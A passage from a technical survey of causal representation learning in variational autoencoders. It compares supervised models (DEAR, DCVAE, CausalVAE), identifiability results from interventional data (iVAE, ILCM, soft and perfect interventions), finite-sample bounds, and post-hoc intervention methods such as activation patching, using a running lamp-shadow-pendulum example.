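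When the true factors are dependent, a disentangled encoder cannot match an independent prior, so $L_{gen}$ stays above some positive number $a$. An entangled encoder can produce independent codes and bring $L_{gen}$ to zero, at the price of a larger label error. Write $b^*$ for the label error of the disentangled encoder and $b$ for the smallest label error among models with $L_{gen}=0$. Shen and colleagues prove that the entangled solution wins whenever

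$$\lambda\,(b-b^*)<a.$$

In the lamp and shadow example with correlation 0.8, $a$ is 0.51, the loss of likelihood calculated earlier. With exact labels and squared error, $b^*$ is 0, and the best independent codes have $b\approx0.42$. At $\lambda=1$ the entangled model therefore has a total loss of 0.42, against 0.51 for the disentangled model. Raising $\lambda$ above about 1.2 makes this entangled model worse than the disentangled one, but other entangled models still have a lower loss. A small amount of mixing between the two codes reduces $L_{gen}$ in proportion to that amount, while the label error grows only with its square. In this example, some slightly entangled encoder therefore has a lower total loss than the disentangled one at every finite $\lambda$. Shen and colleagues add that a very large $\lambda$ makes the generative model hard to train.

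Their own method, DEAR, replaces the independent prior with an SCM:

$$z=f\big((I-\mathbf{A}^T)^{-1}h(\epsilon)\big),$$

where $f$ and $h$ act on each coordinate separately. Now both parts of the loss can reach their minimum together. Shen and colleagues prove that the result is a disentangled encoder if the networks have unlimited capacity and the SCM can represent the true distribution of the factors. Any additional codes keep a Gaussian prior and describe the rest of the picture, so the labels need cover only the concepts of interest.

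DEAR is closely related to the VAE but is not quite one. Its prior and generator have no convenient formula for the KL divergence, so a third network, a discriminator, estimates the gradients as in a generative adversarial network. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) points out that DEAR, unlike CausalVAE, learns no encodings of the noise. If $f$ is invertible, one can still solve the equations backwards for the noise behind a given picture. When intervening, Shen and colleagues allow either keeping that noise, which gives a counterfactual for the picture, or drawing new noise, which gives a sample of what the intervention does in general.

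### Results with fewer labels

Labelling every picture takes a lot of work, so much of DEAR's appeal depends on how few labels it can use. Shen and colleagues trained it on 162,770 CelebA faces, then trained a small classifier on the codes to recognise a combination of six labelled attributes, including age, gender and make-up, from only 100 examples. The classifier reached 83.5% or 84.4% accuracy, depending on whether $f$ was linear. VAEs with the same labels and independent priors reached at most 77.1%. When they trained DEAR with only a tenth of the labels, accuracy fell to 78.1% and 80.3%, still higher than with the VAEs.

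In a harder test, an irrelevant attribute, an open mouth, matched the target in 80% of the training faces but was unrelated to it in the test faces. DEAR's accuracy in the worst-affected group was about 76%, or 70–71% with a tenth of the labels. No competing method exceeded 65%.

A tenth of CelebA is still more than 16,000 labelled faces. Shen and colleagues also tried 0.1%, or 162 faces, which one person could label in an afternoon. All methods generally got worse, but DEAR still outperformed the VAEs, two of which failed completely in the worst-affected group.

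Fan, Kou and Gao (2023), in *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning*, move the causal structure into the encoder. Their model, DCVAE, first encodes the picture in the ordinary way and then applies a normalizing flow, an invertible transformation with a density that is easy to compute:

$$\tilde z_i=z_i\,e^{s_i}+t_i.$$

The networks that compute $s_i$ and $t_i$ receive only the direct causes of concept $i$ in a graph the user supplies. To intervene on a concept, one fixes its value before and after the flow and computes the other concepts in causal order. The encoder receives only the picture, because it could copy the labels if it received them too.

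On the classification task with 100 examples, DCVAE scored 81.0% for faces, against 75.3% for the best VAE without a causal flow. For the pendulum, where the target was whether both angles were positive, DCVAE scored 99.0%, against 98.3% for a plain VAE trained with the same labels. DCVAE and the plain VAE tied at 0.50 on a disentanglement score designed for causally related factors. Fan and colleagues regard that score as limited, but the tie is consistent with the CausalVAE results, where training with labels gave almost the same alignment with or without a causal layer.

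The comparison between DCVAE and DEAR is hard to trust. Fan and colleagues reran DEAR on the face task and got 61.0%, more than 20 points below what Shen and colleagues reported. With 10,000 examples, both DEAR and the plain VAE scored 68.5% with no variation between runs, probably because their classifiers predicted the same label for every face. Fan and colleagues did not compare DCVAE with CausalVAE. They objected that CausalVAE's mask layer prevents changing one concept alone, that it has no spare codes for the rest of a face, and that its four numbers per concept didn't fit their set-up.

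### What a labelled code matches

The proof for DEAR shows that a code gets its meaning from the labels, because minimising the label error alone makes code $i$ a one-to-one function of factor $i$. The SCM prior only removes the conflict that would otherwise move the code away from this solution. Supervision also determines which code corresponds to each factor, whereas the theorems without labels do not.

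But the "true factor" in this proof is the expected label given the picture. For a binary label such as "young", this is the probability that the face is labeled "young", not the person's age. Random labeling mistakes do little harm. If annotators flip one label in ten at random, a probability $p$ becomes $0.1+0.8p$, which is still a one-to-one function of $p$. However, if annotators make a systematic mistake, such as labeling every face with visible teeth as smiling, the code will track teeth, and comparing it with held-out labels from the same annotators won't reveal the mistake.

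Claim 3 is therefore only as reliable as the labels. For the simulated pendulum, the labels come from the renderer, so the claim is about the actual angle, whereas for CelebA it is about how annotators used a word. Labels from a different source, such as recorded birth dates for age, would test the claim much better than another sample of the existing labels.

Supervision might also leave information about a labelled concept in the codes without labels, so that intervening on the concept's own code changes only part of the concept. Fan and colleagues checked for this in DCVAE's 100 codes for faces, six of which had labels. They report that the other 94 contained almost no information about the six labelled attributes.

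### Where the arrows come from

Labels don't determine the causal direction, as the lamp and shadow example showed, so a model that learns its graph from labels needs a further assumption.

In CausalVAE, the further assumption sits in the fitting procedure. Before the main training, Yang and colleagues fit the graph to the labels alone, minimising $\|u-\mathbf{A}^Tu\|^2$ subject to $H(\mathbf{A})=0$. Apply this to the lamp and shadow, each with variance 1 and with correlation 0.8. An arrow from lamp to shadow leaves an average squared error of 1 for the lamp, which has no cause, and 0.36 for the shadow. The reversed arrow gives the same total of 1.36. Now record the lamp's position in units ten times smaller, so that its variance is 100:

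| Arrow | Error for lamp | Error for shadow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp → shadow | 100 | 0.36 | 100.36 |
| Shadow → lamp | 36 | 1 | 37 |

The procedure now favours the wrong direction, but would favour the right one if the shadow were recorded in finer units. For continuous labels, the learned arrow can therefore depend on whether the measurements are in centimetres or millimetres. Yang and colleagues report that their graphs converged to the true one for the smile data and to an almost correct one for the beard data. Those labels are binary and share a scale, so this artefact is less of a concern, but the agreement doesn't show that the method identifies causal direction in general.

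Shen and colleagues are more cautious. They acknowledge that observational data cannot guarantee the correct graph in a general nonparametric setting, and they require the user to supply at least a causal ordering, which lists causes before their effects. Given the ordering, the arrows can be found by identifying which earlier concepts each later one depends on, under standard conditions relating the graph to the distribution. For the pendulum, DEAR started with all six arrows that the ordering allows, and the weights of the two false ones shrank during training. DCVAE did the same in a similar experiment by Fan and colleagues.

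Faces were harder. With only an ordering, DEAR removed most of the false arrows but learned a strong one from youth to gender. Shen and colleagues suspect that the way the photographs were selected caused this error. A collection with many young women and older men links age to gender although neither causes the other, and an ordering doesn't exclude the resulting arrow. The error did not occur when Shen and colleagues supplied more of the true graph.

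The false arrow barely lowered DEAR's classification score, which was 82.8% on 100 examples, against 83.5% with the correct graph, even though an intervention on age in the flawed model would change the person's gender. Good performance on such tasks is evidence that the codes are useful, but very little evidence that the arrows are correct.

The simulator determines the correct graph for the pendulum scenes. For faces, the researchers drew the graph from common knowledge, and the photographs include no experiments that could contradict it. Claim 4 can therefore be checked against a known answer only in the simulated scenes. Even there, a model that learned only correlations would pass tests that intervene on the lamp or pendulum. Intervening on the shadow is more informative, because a correct model must leave the lamp and pendulum unchanged.

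### Counterfactual pictures

Papers in this tradition often describe their edited images as counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) ask when images and labels determine such counterfactuals. In their model, a few discrete labelled factors and some unobserved noise generate an image, and the image determines the labelled factors exactly. They prove that the labelled images almost never determine a counterfactual distribution over images, and that adding the correct causal graph does not solve the problem.

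Their example uses gender, age and grey hair, with grey hair in 20% of young people and 40% of old people. Two models can generate the same labelled images but give different probabilities that a young man photographed without grey hair would have it if he were old. In one model, ageing itself affects hair, and the probability is 0.4. In the other, a hidden cause affects both age and hair, and changing his age alone never turns his hair grey.

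A graph with an arrow from age to hair, and no hidden common cause of the two, excludes the second model but still leaves a range of probabilities. Of 100 young men, say 20 are grey already, and 40 would be grey if all 100 were old. If the first 20 would stay grey, then 20 of the other 80 would turn grey, and the probability for our man is 0.25. If the first 20 would all lose their grey hair, then 40 of the other 80 would turn grey, and the probability is 0.5. The second case is biologically absurd, but the data and the graph permit it. Pan and Bareinboim construct two models within this range that fit equally well, one with probability 0.4 and one with 0.25.

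Unlabeled features cause a further problem. Suppose half the young people and half the old people smile. Smiling might have nothing to do with age, or each person might be disposed to smile only when young or only when old. Both accounts produce the same photographs, but in the second, making somebody older always changes whether they smile. A label for smiling and a graph without an arrow from age to smiling would rule out the second account, but nobody can label everything in a picture.

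Pan and Bareinboim therefore propose a weaker guarantee. The user chooses the labelled features that matter, and the model must meet two conditions:

- It reproduces the observed distribution of images and labels.
- For the chosen features, its counterfactual probabilities lie within the tightest bounds that the labels and the graph imply.

They call such a model counterfactually consistent with respect to those features. For gender in the ageing example, both bounds are 1, so an edit that makes a man older must leave him a man. For hair, any probability from 0.25 to 0.5 is acceptable. Features outside the chosen set may change in any way.

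CausalVAE and DCVAE each return one edited picture, though the evidence may allow many, and the form of their equations determines which one. In both models, each concept increases with its own noise when its causes stay fixed. For a continuous concept with independent noise, this assumption determines the counterfactual. For example, a shadow longer than 90% of the shadows at its original angle will also be longer than 90% of those at the new angle. The assumption rules out the altered shadow equation in which the noise changes sign above 15 degrees, which may well be reasonable for shadows. It also gives claim 5 an explicit assumption for the labelled concepts, but not for the rest of the picture. It can be tested with a simulator but not with more labelled photographs.

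## Training with data from interventions

Labels for every factor don't determine the direction of a causal arrow, because they describe only one joint distribution. Identifiability theorems apply to data whose distribution varies, for example because somebody moved the lamp in some of the photographs. Under these theorems, all models that fit such data agree on the codes, up to a stated ambiguity. The meaning of a code then follows from assumptions about how the data arose, which critics can inspect. Nobody has to label the factors or name a code after watching a sweep.

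### A prior that changes with the conditions

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) gave what it describes as the first rigorous identifiability proof for VAEs. Its model, iVAE, requires a second observed variable $u$ with each photograph, such as the time of day. The factors' distributions must change with $u$, but $u$ need not reveal the value of any factor. iVAE replaces the fixed prior with $p(z|u)=\prod_i p(z_i|u)$, so the codes may have different distributions in the morning and the afternoon but must be independent within each. The decoder is the same for every value of $u$.

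This is enough to exclude the 45-degree turn of the lamp and pendulum codes. Suppose the lamp's position has variance 1 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, while the pendulum's variance stays at 1. In the afternoon, the turned codes have a covariance of $(1-4)/2=-1.5$. A prior with independent codes can't reproduce this covariance, so the turned model fits worse. But if only the lamp's average position had changed, by 2, the turned codes would still be independent, with means of 1.41 and −1.41, and both models would fit equally well. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that some linear mixing always remains possible for Gaussian codes when only their means change.

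The general theorem compares conditions. Ignore noise in the picture, and write the log density of code $i$ under condition $u$ as $\lambda_i(u)\cdot T_i(z_i)$ plus terms that are either the same under every condition or don't depend on the code. For a Gaussian, $T_i$ consists of $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. Then

$$\log\frac{p(x|u)}{p(x|u_0)}=\sum_i\big(\lambda_i(u)-\lambda_i(u_0)\big)\cdot T_i(z_i)+\text{const}.$$

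The decoder's Jacobian cancels because it is the same under both conditions. Two models that fit equally well have the same left-hand side, so their right-hand sides must also be equal. With $n$ codes and $k$ functions in each $T_i$, there are $nk$ unknown functions. Having $nk+1$ sufficiently different conditions gives enough equations to solve for them. The functions of one model are therefore an affine map of the other's.

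Smoothness assumptions reduce this map to a reordering if $k$ is at least 2, or if $k=1$ and the function is not monotonic, as with $z_i^2$ when only the variances change. The codes then match the true factors up to order and elementwise rescaling, which is claim 3. For four Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, this requires nine conditions.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial time series with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, using the segment as $u$. They scored it by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between codes and true factors after the best one-to-one matching. iVAE scored above 95%, while an ordinary VAE and two disentanglement methods failed to recover the sources. The data were generated to meet the theorem's assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed identifiability for discrete observations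 in the published paper, but later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

### Why independent codes have no arrows

The shadow depends on the lamp within every condition, so the two factors violate iVAE's independence assumption. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that iVAE's prior can't capture such dependencies.

iVAE could still find the noise terms $U_1$ and $U_2$ in the lamp and shadow example. If the variance of $U_1$ rises to 4 in the afternoon, the reversed model's noise terms $V_1$ and $V_2$ acquire a covariance of 1.44, which rules them out as codes. But there are two ways to interpret the $U$s. Perhaps the lamp moves the shadow and the camera photographs both. Or perhaps $U_1$ and $U_2$ are themselves the factors, neither affects the other, and the mixing function draws the shadow at $0.8U_1+0.6U_2$. Both accounts give the same photographs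 under every condition, because iVAE's decoder combines the causal equations with the camera.

Khemakhem and colleagues obtained causal directions from brain scans, but with an additional step. For two measured variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, they recover the noise terms and test which variable is independent of which noise term. If $x_1$ is independent of the second noise term and every other pair of variable and noise term is dependent, then $x_1$ causes $x_2$. These tests need measurements of the causal variables themselves, such as activity in two brain regions, but in photographs those variables are hidden.

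### How interventions exclude the reversed model

Return to the true model, $Z_1:=U_1$ and $Z_2:=0.8Z_1+0.6U_2$, and let a motor set the lamp's position at random with variance 4. The shadow follows the lamp, so its variance rises to $0.64\times4+0.36=2.92$. The reversed model can't match these data with an intervention on either factor:

| | Variance of lamp | Variance of shadow | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
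| Data with the lamp set by the motor | 4 | 2.92 | 3.2 |
| Reversed model, intervention on lamp | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed model, intervention on shadow | 2.23 | 2.92 | 2.34 |

The reversed model could fit if the intervention changed both factors at once. The argument therefore holds only if the motor acts on just one factor.

So far we have taken the factors as known. A model trained only on photographs can also learn different codes for the factors, and interventions on the lamp are then not enough to determine how one factor affects the other. Let the codes be $z_1=Z_1$ and $z_2=Z_2+cZ_1$ for some number $c$. Then $z_2=(0.8+c)z_1+0.6U_2$, whether or not the motor sets the lamp. Every value of $c$ fits the photographs equally well, and $c=-0.8$ removes the arrow from $z_1$ to $z_2$.

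Suppose someone performs a perfect intervention on the shadow by blocking it and projecting a stripe at a random position $W$ instead. The second code becomes $W+cZ_1$, which depends on the lamp unless $c=0$. Under a perfect intervention, the code must be independent of the lamp, so $c$ must be 0.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result for linear causal equations and linear mixing. One intervention on each factor is sufficient, and if one factor lacks an intervention, there are different models that no amount of data can distinguish. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the result for perfect interventions to cases with more factors than measurements, provided the noise is not Gaussian.

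### The implicit latent causal model

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, built a VAE for pairs of pictures that show the same scene before and after an intervention. Nobody records which factor the intervention changed. The assumed process has four steps:

1. Draw the noise, compute the factors from the SCM and render the first picture.
2. Choose one factor at random, or none.
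3. Give that factor a new random value that ignores its causes, and keep the noise of all other factors.
4. Recompute the factors and render the second picture.

Because the other noise terms stay the same, the second picture is a counterfactual version of the first. Such pairs contain more information than separate collections of pictures from before and after the intervention.

Brehmer and colleagues prove that two models with the same distribution of pairs must agree on the codes, the graph and the equations, up to order and elementwise rescaling. They assume that the factors are real numbers, that every factor is sometimes the target of a perfect intervention, that the factors determine the picture and vice versa, and that each equation is smoothly invertible in its noise.

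A rough proof for the lamp and shadow uses the map $\varphi$ from the codes of one fitting model to the codes of another. An intervention on the shadow leaves the lamp unchanged, while an intervention on the lamp leaves the shadow's noise unchanged, so the two interventions lie on different surfaces in the space of all pairs. The map $\varphi$ must take each surface in the first model to a surface in the second, which matches the interventions in one model to those in the other.

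After an intervention on the shadow, its new value is independent of the old scene, and the same must be true of the matching code in the second model. So $\varphi$ must map the shadow's new random value to a code whose distribution doesn't depend on the lamp's position. On the real line there are only two smooth ways to do this, one increasing and one decreasing, and $\varphi$ can't switch smoothly between them as the lamp moves. The second model's code therefore depends only on the shadow. Once the codes match, the same interventions must also affect the same factors in both models, and the proof derives the graph and the equations from this.

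#### How the network learns the arrows

Brehmer and colleagues first tried a VAE whose codes were the factors and whose prior contained an explicit graph. It is hard to learn the factors without the graph or the graph without the factors, and training could get stuck on a wrong graph. Their implicit latent causal model (ILCM) avoids an explicit graph by using *noise encodings* as its codes. A noise encoding is the value that a factor's noise would need to have for the ordinary equations to produce the scene. Take a scene with $U_1=1$ and $U_2=0.5$:

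| | Lamp and shadow | Noise encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1.1 | 1, 0.5 |
| After setting the lamp to −1 | −1, −0.5 | −1, 0.5 |
| After setting the shadow to −0.4 | 1, −0.4 | 1, −2 |

Setting the lamp changes both factors but only one noise encoding. The encodings therefore show which factor was the target.

The encoder computes noise encodings for both pictures. A simple function then estimates how likely each factor is to be the target, based on how much its encoding changed. For the other factors, the model uses the same encoding in both pictures. The decoder draws each picture from its encodings.

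The causal equations enter through the prior for the target's new encoding $\tilde e_i$:

$$p(\tilde e_i\,|\,e)=\tilde p(\tilde z_i)\left|\frac{\partial\tilde z_i}{\partial\tilde e_i}\right|,\qquad \tilde z_i=s_i(\tilde e_i;e_{\setminus i}).$$

Here $\tilde p$ is a standard Gaussian, $e_{\setminus i}$ stands for the other encodings, and the network learns the function $s_i$. When the shadow is the target, its new encoding is $(\tilde z_2-0.8e_1)/0.6$, which depends on the lamp. The prior fits best if $s_2$ turns this into a number independent of the lamp. Up to rescaling, the function that does so is $0.6\tilde e_2+0.8e_1$, which is the shadow's own equation. The lamp's new encoding is already independent of the shadow's noise, so $s_1$ does not need $e_2$. After training, one can find the arrows by checking which encodings each function depends on, or by running a standard causal discovery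 algorithm on the recovered factors.

Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the pair, averaged over the possible targets. An extra term favours spreading predictions across all targets, which helps prevent some codes from going unused.

#### Results on simulated pictures

Brehmer and colleagues compared the ILCM with two other VAEs. The dVAE trains on the same pairs but assumes independent factors, and the β-VAE treats all pictures as unrelated. The Causal3DIdent dataset shows rendered objects under coloured spotlights, with three factors and six causal graphs. The CausalCircuit dataset shows a simulated robot arm that can press touch-sensitive lights, which can switch on other lights.

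| DCI disentanglement | ILCM | dVAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor toy data | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Causal3DIdent | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| CausalCircuit | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

With the standard discovery algorithm, the ILCM's codes gave the correct graph every time, while the graphs from the dVAE's codes differed from the true ones by 1, 1.67 and 5 edges on average. But the dVAE identified the intervention targets just as accurately, in 96% to 100% of cases. It may have learned something close to the noise encodings, which are independent and change one at a time, as the dVAE assumes. This comparison is stronger evidence for building causal equations into the model than the CausalVAE results, where a VAE with the same labels and no causal layer scored about as well.

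The robot arm also shows how a latent sweep differs from an intervention. In the sweep, Brehmer and colleagues varied the arm's factor and held the others fixed, and only the arm moved. When they intervened on the arm and let the model compute the effects, the arm switched on lights, which could switch on other lights. The sweep concerns claim 2, that a code changes only one attribute, while the intervention concerns claim 4, that arrows among the codes predict the effects of interventions.

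Under the theorem's assumptions, the model also supports claim 5, that its counterfactuals for individual cases are correct, but this depends on the form of the equations. Brehmer and colleagues note that one can rewrite almost any SCM so that its equations are invertible in the noise. The rewriting preserves the effects of interventions but may change the counterfactuals.

The experiments used only synthetic data, and the paper reports no error bars. The method worked reliably for up to about ten factors. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, which violates the assumption of real-valued factors. Angles that can turn full circle also violate this assumption. A circle has many rotations that preserve a uniform distribution. Brehmer and colleagues construct two models with circular factors, one with a causal arrow and one without, that produce identical pairs.

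Suitable pairs are also hard to collect. Video of a person handling objects is the obvious source, but other things change between frames, so the noise is unlikely to stay exactly the same.

### What each kind of data buys

Most experiments can't repeat a scene with the same noise. Instead, they produce separate datasets, called environments, each collected under different interventions or conditions. The theorems for environments differ in their assumptions and in what they leave undetermined.

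Soft interventions are often easier to carry out than perfect ones. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) studies them for nonlinear causal equations and polynomial mixing. It assumes that adding multiples of other factors can't hide an intervention's effects, and it gives conditions on means, variances and higher moments that guarantee this.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) treat nonparametric models, which assume no particular form for the equations or the mixing function. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) classify that work among results that need perfect interventions and knowledge of which environments share a target. They prove that, when each intervention has a single target, this knowledge is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling.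 In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) cite results for nonlinear mixing that use two different perfect interventions per factor, plus data without interventions.

CITRIS (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) learns from time series with records of which factors were intervened on. According to Brehmer and colleagues, it assumes that causes take time to act. Under this assumption, causal arrows can run only from earlier frames to later ones, so their direction is known.

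Ng and colleagues allow soft or perfect interventions on several unknown factors at once, with almost any smooth invertible mixing function. But they restrict the causal equations, for example to a nonlinear function of the causes plus Gaussian noise, and they need many environments. One of their assumptions requires $2n+m+1$ environments, where $n$ is the number of factors and $m$ is the number of pairs that remain dependent given all the other factors. The pendulum scene has four factors and five such pairs, including lamp and pendulum, which are dependent given their shared effects, so this assumption requires $8+5+1=14$ environments, and a second assumption requires even more.

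Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that far fewer environments can suffice if everything is linear.

| Data | Restrictions on the model | Match between codes and factors | Arrows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions that change the factors' distributions | Factors independent within each condition | Order and rescaling | None | Khemakhem and colleagues |
| One perfect intervention per factor | Linear equations and mixing | Order and scale | All | Squires and colleagues |
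| One soft intervention per factor | Nonlinear equations, polynomial mixing | Mixed with ancestors | Ancestry only | *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* |
| Two perfect interventions per factor, plus data without interventions | Nonlinear mixing allowed | Order and rescaling | All | Results cited by Chen and colleagues |
| Pairs from before and after a perfect intervention | Real-valued factors, same noise in both pictures | Order and rescaling | All | Brehmer and colleagues |
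| Time series with recorded interventions | No effects within a time step | Codes for the causal factors | From earlier to later steps | CITRIS |
| General environments with unknown targets | Additive Gaussian noise, nonparametric mixing | Mixed with some direct causes | All | Ng and colleagues |
| At least as many general environments as factors | Linear, at most one Gaussian noise term | Mixed with some direct causes | All | Chen and colleagues |
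| A few environments with several perfect interventions each | Linear equations and mixing | Order and scale | All | Lee and colleagues |

### Codes mixed with their causes

Soft interventions are weaker evidence because they leave the target connected to its causes. Suppose tilting the floor changes the shadow's equation from $Z_2:=0.8Z_1+0.6U_2$ to $Z_2:=0.3Z_1+W$. The mixed code $z_2=Z_2+cZ_1$ then depends on the lamp with strength $0.8+c$ before the change and $0.3+c$ after it. The change is a valid soft intervention on $z_2$ for any $c$, so the data can't exclude the mixed code. Brehmer and colleagues use the same construction to show that their theorem fails for soft interventions. But no $c$ makes both strengths zero, so the model must still include an arrow from the lamp in at least one environment.

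With $c=0.5$, the mixed code has a correlation of 0.98 with the shadow's position, so a score such as MCC would be high. Latent sweeps are misleading too, as they were for the code that added the lamp's position to the pendulum's angle. Sweeping $z_2$ moves only the shadow, while sweeping the lamp code moves both factors, even though that code matches the lamp exactly.

Holding $z_2$ constant also doesn't keep the shadow in place, since it still moves with the lamp. A claim about painting a stripe on the floor that relied on this code would therefore be wrong.

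How much mixing remains depends on the theorem. "Up to ancestors" means that a code may contain any direct or indirect cause of its factor. Ng and colleagues narrow this to *surrounding parents*, which are direct causes of the factor that are also direct causes of everything the factor directly affects. Suppose the shadow falls on a light sensor that turns a dial, and the lamp affects the dial only through the shadow. The lamp is not a direct cause of the dial, so it is not a surrounding parent of the shadow, and the shadow's code cannot contain it. The dial's code may still contain the shadow.

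In the original pendulum scene, the shadow's position and length have no effects, so both of their direct causes, the lamp and the pendulum, count as surrounding parents. The shadow codes may therefore contain information about the lamp and the pendulum. The lamp and pendulum codes can't contain information about other factors, because the lamp and the pendulum have no causes in the model. Soft interventions can thus certify claim 3 for some codes in a model but not for others.

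The arrows can also be incomplete. If the data reveal only ancestry, one would learn that the lamp affects the dial but not whether it does so directly.

*Implicit Causal Representation Learning via Switchable Mechanisms* (Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Gharaee and colleagues, 2024) extends the ILCM to soft interventions. It adds a variable, estimated from the difference between the two pictures, that represents how the intervention changed the target's equation. The paper reports a theorem that identifies codes up to rescaling when the targets are known. Knowing the target does not by itself exclude $Z_2+cZ_1$, so the theorem must also depend on the paper's assumptions about how interventions change the equations.

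Mistaking a soft intervention for a perfect one is harder to detect. In the tilted-floor example, a model that assumes a perfect intervention can choose $c=-0.3$. Its second code is then independent of the lamp after the intervention, as a perfect intervention requires, and the model fits the data perfectly. But the code is not the shadow's position, and the arrow has strength 0.5 instead of 0.8. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, but painting a stripe would, because the model predicts that the stripe will move with the lamp.

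### From the theorem to a trained network

A theorem about all models that fit perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular network has found one. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists four conditions that must hold before iVAE's theory applies to a trained model:

- The decoder and prior can represent any function they might need.
- The encoder's family of distributions includes the true distribution of codes given the data.
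- There are infinitely many data.
- Training finds the global optimum.

No real training run meets all four. The second condition is demanding for ordinary encoders, whose restricted form also makes VAEs favour certain axes.

The explicit model that Brehmer and colleagues tried first shows why the fourth condition matters. It represented the same class of causal models as the ILCM and trained on the same kind of pairs, so the same theorem covered it, but it could still get stuck on a wrong graph. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) recommends separating what the ideal distribution determines from how to estimate it, whether an algorithm can compute the estimate, and how uncertain the result is, and an identifiability theorem covers only the first.

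The theorem suggests a check on training. If its assumptions hold, runs with different random seeds that fit equally well should agree on the codes up to the stated ambiguity. Disagreement would mean that an assumption is false or that training has not come close enough to the optimum. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the runs may share a bias or a false assumption, such as treating a tilted floor as a perfect intervention.

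A good fit to the observed conditions also doesn't guarantee correct predictions for new ones. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses both problems with log-density ratios between conditions, the quantity used in the iVAE proof. If two models agree on the observed conditions, a map relates their codes, and the models agree on a new condition exactly when this map preserves that condition's log-density ratio. For example, a model trained on interventions that move either the lamp or the pendulum needs a further assumption before one can trust its predictions for moving both at once.

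### How much data is enough

Lee and colleagues provide some of the few results for finite data. They assume that the causal equations are linear and that each measurement is a noiseless linear combination of the factors. Each intervention holds several unknown factors constant. For every pair of factors, some environment must hold the first constant and leave the second free, and another must do the reverse. Six environments can meet this requirement for 20 factors if each factor is constant in a different set of three environments. Single-factor interventions would require 20 environments. The method also needs one environment without interventions, and noise at two different scales.

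The method uses the fact that a factor held constant contributes no variation to the measurements. If the lamp is constant, the measurements vary only in the direction in which the shadow changes them, which is the shadow's column of the mixing matrix. With more factors, the method finds each column by comparing the directions of variation across environments. It then recovers the factors and finds the arrows by comparing the factors' covariances at the two noise scales.

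Let $n$ be the number of samples, $p$ the number of measurements, $d$ the number of factors and $r$ the largest number of factors left free in any environment with interventions. With probability at least $1-1/(pn)$, the typical error in a column of the mixing matrix is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}}.$$

The method also recovers the exact graph if the weakest arrow is stronger than a constant times $\sqrt{d^2\log(pn)/n}$. Ignoring the logarithm, detecting an arrow half as strong takes about four times as many samples, and so does detecting an arrow of the same strength among twice as many factors. Halving the method's error also takes about four times as many samples. Lee and colleagues know of only one earlier work with error bounds for this problem, by Acartürk and colleagues (2024). Its error shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

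These bounds describe how errors shrink, but their constants are unspecified, so they don't tell us how many photographs are required. The constants also get worse when two factors change the measurements in nearly the same way, as a lamp and a pendulum might if a photograph showed only the shadow. The bounds apply to an estimator built from covariance matrices, not to a VAE with a nonlinear decoder trained by gradient descent. Chen and colleagues, whose method is also linear, focus on identifiability with infinite data and suggest the work of Lee and colleagues as a direction for studying finite samples.

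## Intervening on an autoencoder after training

Labels, causal orderings and experimental data must be available before training starts, so they are little help to someone who already has a trained VAE and wants to know what its codes do. The post-hoc approach changes something inside the trained network and measures the result.

The case for intervening after training is strong because an experiment on a network requires no assumptions about what causes what in the world. It also shows the same example with and without a change, which an experiment on the world can't do. Bose, Monti and Grover (2022) make this point about image generators in general in *Controllable Generative Modeling via Causal Reasoning*. They add that building structure in during training often makes the generator worse at its main task and can't help with the many generators already trained.

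The results also concern the network that people will use, which may fall well short of the perfect fit that identifiability theorems assume. Disentanglement varies so much between random seeds that knowing how somebody trained a VAE is a poor substitute for examining it.

### Four levels of intervention

In *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, Roy (2025) proposed intervening on a VAE at four levels. The multi-level framework of Roy, Misra and colleagues is an expanded version of the same work. For the pendulum scene, the levels would work as follows.

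An *input edit* changes one true factor in a photograph, such as the position of a lamp. Encoding the photograph before and after the edit shows how every code, and every unit in the encoder's earlier layers, changes. Input edits require a simulator or labelled factors to confirm that only the chosen factor changed.

A latent sweep varies each code of an encoded photograph from −3 to 3, producing a set of pictures to compare with the original reconstruction.

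*Activation patching* means running the network on one input while overwriting one unit with the value it had for another. Suppose the first input is a photograph with a lamp on the left, and the second is a photograph with the lamp on the right. If overwriting the unit moves the lamp in the output to the right, that unit helps to carry the lamp's position.

*Causal mediation analysis* first encodes a photograph and an edited version of it. The difference between the results is the total effect of the edit. The analysis then runs the original photograph again, replacing only one component's activations with those from the edited version. The part of the total effect that reappears is the part that passes through that component.

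The mediation results are hard to interpret. On dSprites, a data set of simple white shapes on black, Roy and colleagues measured how strongly each of a β-VAE's three convolutional layers mediated changes in shape. The first two layers scored 0.139 and 0.120, and the third scored 0.001. They concluded that the early layers mediate most of the effect and the third only refines the result. But the encoder is a simple chain, so all information about shape must pass through the third layer to reach the codes. Replacing all of that layer's activations would reproduce the total effect. The low score must therefore come from some detail of the measurement, such as patching one channel at a time.

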